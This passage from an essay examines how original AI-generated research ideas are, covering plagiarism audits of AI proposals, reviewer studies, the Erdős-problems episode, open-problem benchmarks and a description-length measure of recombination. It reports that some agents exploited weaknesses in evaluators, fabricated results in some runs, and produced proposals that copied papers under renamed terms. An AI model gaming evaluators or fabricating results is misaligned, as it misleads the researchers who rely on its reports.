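The authors confirmed 12 of the 18 cases that scored 4 or 5, which is 24% of all the documents. The other six were not confirmed because some authors could not be reached. Including them would raise the share to 36%.

One of the copied proposals was titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Each part of its method matched a part of a 2023 paper but had a new name, so searching for the proposal's terms would not have led to the paper. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph".

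People who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more, and the final figures include these corrections. A larger limitation is that the experts examined no human-written proposals, so the study cannot show whether human ideas would survive the same search. A match also doesn't prove that the model copied, since two researchers can reach the same method independently. But the experts considered only papers available before the model's training ended, so it could have learned from any of the sources.

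The copied proposals had also passed an automatic check. A model searched for similar papers, compared the ten closest with the proposal and discarded the proposal if one matched. This removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then tested whether two models could detect the copying:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
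|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they were given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies in a smaller test. Every proposal in these tests was a copy, so the percentages do not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original proposal.

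### Why reviewers had rated such ideas as more novel

The code that produced the 36 new proposals came from a study that appeared to find the opposite. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote one idea, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all of them in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ideas came from the AI. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

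The reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea and also judged whether it was exciting, feasible and likely to work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers that made an idea less novel, but they were not searching for a hidden source, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts were. When those experts examined four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, they gave one a 5 and another a 4, and the researchers who wrote the sources agreed.

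The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the researchers ranked their submitted ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed often. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

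Claude generated 4,000 ideas on each topic to produce the ones that reviewers saw, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The share of new ideas fell over successive batches, even though the researchers gave the model the earlier titles and told it not to repeat them. A daydreaming loop that drew on the same model and papers would probably also produce fewer new ideas over time.

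In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a randomly chosen idea on a topic they preferred, spent about 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Idea only | After the experiments |
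|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on both measures, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance.

The fall in novelty scores must come from how people judged the ideas, because carrying out an idea cannot change whether somebody had it before. Perhaps a method that sounded unusual in a proposal looked simple or familiar once reviewers could read the code and results. Whatever the reason, a novelty score for an untested idea partly measures how new the idea sounds on paper.

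### What newer agents produce

All of these proposals came from 2024 models. More recent studies use newer models, and some use agents that carry out their own ideas.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how far AI-generated ideas move from their starting point. They gave research agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields. They used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between each idea and the average of its five papers. A distance of zero means that the two lists point in the same direction. The AI ideas averaged 0.322, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five averaged 0.410.

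Instructions and procedure affected the scores. Models that proposed an idea in a single step averaged 0.265, while a system whose agents debated proposals and were told to produce something "unlike anything seen before" averaged 0.382. No system scored as high as the human papers.

But distance is not the same as novelty, since a new idea can be close to its sources and a distant one can be nonsense. A human paper may also cite one of the five only in passing and deal with something else, which would raise the average distance for human papers. The study is better evidence about the range of ideas than about the originality of any one of them.

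*Heuresis* (2026) reports a test in which agents also ran the experiments. The test compared six ways of searching for ideas, from a greedy search for higher scores to methods that favour variety. The agents worked on training language models, on learning from rewards and on making models forget selected information. Across 3,222 scored runs, no idea was rated "Original", and only a few were rated "Minor Similarity". These labels match the two lowest scores on Gupta and Pruthi's scale.

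The search methods could steer agents towards more novel ideas or better-performing ones, but rarely both. Only one of the comparatively novel ideas reached a top ten by quality. The researchers also confirmed 40 fabrications in a subset of 1,628 runs, so a surprising result could be false as well as unoriginal.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked at finished solutions. Seven leading models each attempted 36 engineering tasks three times, and the researchers analysed each model's best attempt at each task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories, using the changes to the code and the agents' notes. The researchers then checked by hand every solution it had labelled a novel approach.

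The largest category, with 111 solutions, contained those that added several established techniques to a standard approach. Sixteen solutions exploited a weakness in the evaluator. Only three (1.2%) counted as novel after the manual check. This could be an undercount, because nobody checked by hand whether Opus had overlooked novel solutions in other categories.

The three novel solutions also had familiar parts. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the picture were moving, shifting them accordingly and correcting what remained. In another, LongCat 2.0 found that a small set of bits in one type of component acted as a choke point for a whole neural network. Li and colleagues counted the three as novel because the solutions relied on something about the particular task that standard approaches would not suggest. None would have qualified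 under a stricter rule that required new components.

An idea can also be absent from the literature but familiar to people who work on the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the research questions of two papers, and the papers' authors assessed the results. Both authors found that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. Researchers often leave early attempts out of their papers, so someone searching the literature could easily have classed such hypotheses as new.

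### Ten problems "listed as open"

Tests of whether an idea is new can go wrong even in mathematics, where they seem simpler because a problem is either solved or not. This happened to OpenAI in October 2025 with problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

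Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

GPT-5's work was still useful because it found solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, a form of the undiscovered public knowledge that Swanson described. The mistake was to treat one person's list as a record of everything mathematicians had proved. The agent that called negative pheromones a "new idea" had no list to consult and made a similar mistake.

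Within a year, AI systems were solving problems that really were open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points in a plane. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Related techniques were used on other important problems within days, and mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

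On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Anthropic published Claude's invariant subspace counterexample in December.

These successes show that AI can produce mathematics that is new to the world, but not how often it succeeds, because companies rarely publish their failed attempts. To measure the success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 from 652 open problems on his site for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Five AI systems attempted each problem with a budget of $300 and no human help, and they had to prove their answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two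 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A larger budget might have changed these results.

### Keeping the answer out of the inputs

A fixed set of open problems also controls for what a model could have learned in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the web page for the same test, states that in August 2026 nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 problems. A model whose training ended before then cannot have memorised one. Once people or machines solve a problem, researchers can leave it out when they test newer models. The control depends on how thorough the search for earlier proofs was, as Bloom's experience in 2025 showed.

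People can also pose questions whose answers exist but stay encrypted until a fixed date. Kosmos's match with the unpublished mouse results was a similar test. These methods keep the answer from the model, but it may still know every technique needed to reach that answer.

A stricter method is to remove everything written after a certain date. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in a 2019 materials science study in *Nature*. Their program processed about 3.3 million abstracts and represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then looked for materials that no abstract had yet described as "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but whose lists resembled the list for that word.

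The method was tested by repeating it with only the abstracts available in various earlier years. On average, the program's top 50 materials were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years as random materials from the same literature. With abstracts from before 2009, the top five included a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, which researchers reported as a good thermoelectric in 2012.

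The date limit rules out copying from the later papers. But the test mainly measures whether the program can predict what researchers will study, and those researchers may have followed the same hints in the literature. People had also chosen the property to start from, so the program only had to rank materials.

Language models trained on old text allow a broader test, because they can answer questions and propose theories. In 2025 a team led from the University of Zurich presented Ranke-4B, a set of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, a larger model from 2026, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931.

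Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training such a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. This demanding test is attractive because nearly everyone regards the theory as original and the correct answer is now known.

The first difficulty is leakage of later knowledge into the training text. A scanned book from 1905 may include a preface from 1960, and a library may list a modern edition under the work's original date. If a collection contained 10 million documents and one in 100,000 was a later document with the wrong date, the training text would include 100 documents from after the cut-off. A single popular account of curved space-time could spoil the test. Talkie's developers found that their model had learned some facts about the Second World War.

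The person asking the questions can also leak the answer. A physicist who asks the model whether gravity might be a property of space and time has already supplied much of Einstein's idea. Even a neutral question can turn into a hint if the physicist keeps rewording it until the reply looks right. In a fair test, the researchers would choose the questions in advance and report every answer.

Leakage can sometimes strengthen a negative result. Tang and Yang limited their agents to papers available at the time, but the models' training data may have included later research. Any such leakage should have helped the agents predict which topics would become common in the following year. The AI ideas still covered only 28.5% of those topics, compared with 36.5% for the human papers.

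The other difficulty is that there is little old text. Current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many as Ranke-4B did, and only a small part of what survives from before 1911 is physics. If the old-text model failed to find general relativity, it might be because it had trained on too little text to reason well about anything, so a success without leakage would be much more informative than a failure.

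Even if the model succeeded, a sceptic could say that it had only recombined ideas and observations available by 1911. By then, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one structure, and Einstein had noticed the link between gravity and acceleration. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The sceptic could say the same of Einstein, so "recombination" needs a more exact definition.

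### Measuring recombination by description length

One way to make it exact is to ask how much someone would have to add to the inputs to specify the output. Let *D* be everything the system received and *y* what it produced. The quantity *K*(*y*|*D*), called conditional Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *y* when it can read *D*. *K*(*y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* without *D*. An output is recombinant to the degree that *D* shortens its description:

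*R* = 1 − *K*(*y*|*D*) / *K*(*y*)

An *R* close to 1 means the inputs contain almost all of the output, and an *R* close to 0 means they contain almost none.

Suppose each of the delivery firm's 400 papers includes a computer program. Nine bits are enough to identify any one of them, since 2⁹ is 512. The table compares four possible outputs, each of which takes 20,000 bits to describe without the folder. Its figures hold only if no shorter descriptions exist, and they omit the few bits needed for instructions such as "copy this" or "join these".

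| Output | Bits needed with the folder | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one program | 9 | almost 100% |
| Parts of two programs, joined by 1,000 bits of new code | 1,018 | 95% |
| Parts of two programs, joined by 8,000 bits of new code | 8,018 | 60% |
| The results of 20,000 coin flips | 20,000 | 0% |

The firm's overnight program might be in the second row. It is mostly recombination but far from a copy, because the 1,000 new bits had to make two methods work together. The coin flips are the least recombinant output, yet they have no use. *R* therefore measures only how recombinant an output is. Boden's other conditions, that an idea be surprising and valuable, need separate tests.

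No program can calculate *K*(*y*|*D*) for every output. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all possible texts in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. But this program would describe that text in little more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

In practice, auditors can only find an upper limit on the length of a proposal's shortest description. If an auditor discovers that a proposal copies a known paper, the proposal can be described briefly by citing that paper, which proves that it is highly recombinant. If the auditor finds no source, a shorter description may still exist. Gupta and Pruthi's detectors missed copying in this way when they had no source to compare.

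The result also depends on knowing *D*. Suppose the model's training text contained a trillion documents, one of them a forum post with the firm's combined program. Forty bits would be enough to identify the post, so *R* would rise from 95% to 99.8%, although the output was the same. Companies seldom publish their training text, so outsiders usually cannot do this calculation even roughly.

It is also unclear what *D* should include. Suppose it includes the whole system (the model's weights, the harness and the instructions), and a 64-bit starting number determines the software's random choices. Anyone with *D* could then rerun the system and get the same output, so that number and a short instruction would describe everything the agent wrote overnight, however original it seemed. On this choice of *D*, any closed computer system does almost nothing but recombine, so the charge is true but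 uninformative.

Part of the problem is that *K* ignores how long a program takes to run. In mathematics, a short program could list possible proofs until it reached one that answered a given question. By this measure, the shortest proof of any theorem adds almost nothing to the axioms and the question, even if nobody could find it in a lifetime. The dispute over AM had the same difficulty, since AM's starting concepts implied the theory of primes but did not make it easy to reach.

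A measure with a time limit can count discoveries that are hard to extract from *D*, much as epiplexity does for patterns in data. Let *K*ᵗ(*y*|*D*) be the length of the shortest program that, given *D*, prints *y* within *t* steps. Suppose *D* contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. "Print the smaller prime factor" is a short description, but no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. With a realistic limit, the shortest known description has to spell out the prime, which takes about 1,000 bits.

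With a time limit, the quantity can in principle be computed by running every short program for *t* steps. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, so nobody could do this for a real idea. Under this measure, a claim of originality depends on the inputs, the time allowed and the descriptions that people have thought to try.

### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Franceschelli and Musolesi treat the difference as one of kind and distinguish three ways to get from known examples to new ones. If the examples are points along a line, interpolation finds new points between them and extrapolation finds points beyond the ends. "Hyperpolation" finds points off the line, in a direction none of the examples showed. They argue that transformational creativity requires hyperpolation and that language-model agents do not yet achieve it.

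They apply this to a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived. The model simplified a series of expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a general formula. They count this as extrapolation rather than the invention of a new law to explain observations, because the model continued a pattern already in the expressions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which predates OpenAI's August results, also describes the best AI mathematics as the use of known techniques and says that building new theory "from whole cloth" would be a significant step.

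The description-length account supports the opposite view. *R* can take any value between 0 and 1, and no value marks where recombination ends. Gupta and Pruthi had to choose where on their scale plagiarism began, and other researchers could reasonably choose differently. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the mathematician Terence Tao sees a similar spectrum in AI proofs. At one end a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it combines known results in ways that can count as real research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a proof belongs.

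Some famous transformations were also small changes to what people already knew. Kekulé replaced an open chain of carbon atoms with a closed one. Non-Euclidean geometry replaced one of Euclid's assumptions and kept the rest. Either change might take only a few dozen bits to describe given the old theory, compared with the 1,000 bits of new code in the firm's program. If so, a transformational idea can be more recombinant than a routine piece of engineering.

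Someone who believes in a difference of kind can reply that this only shows that length is the wrong measure, and that Kekulé's idea was special because of how much chemistry it opened up. This is a good objection to using *R* as a measure of importance. But consequences also come in degrees, since an idea can open up a little new work or a lot, and they take time to appear. The unit distance result began to look important when related techniques solved other problems, which no test on the day of the announcement could have measured.

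An idea that is short to describe can also take a long search to find. There are about a million possible changes of 20 bits, and most of them would ruin a theory. The achievement is finding the right one and recognising that it is right. A system with a reliable evaluator can try many changes, as Épi did with its packings. Without a test, somebody has to judge which strange idea deserves more work, and the Si studies suggest that experts often disagree about this.

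The strongest argument for a difference in kind concerns evidence rather than ideas. As the fish-oil case showed, an agent that can only reread its inputs can't gather new evidence the way an agent with a laboratory can.

For ideas themselves, the case for a difference of degree seems stronger. The argument for a difference of kind relies on a claim about what language models cannot do, and one clear counterexample would refute that claim. A model trained only on text from before 1911 that arrived at general relativity would be one. If the model failed, the cause could be either a lack of ability or too little training text.
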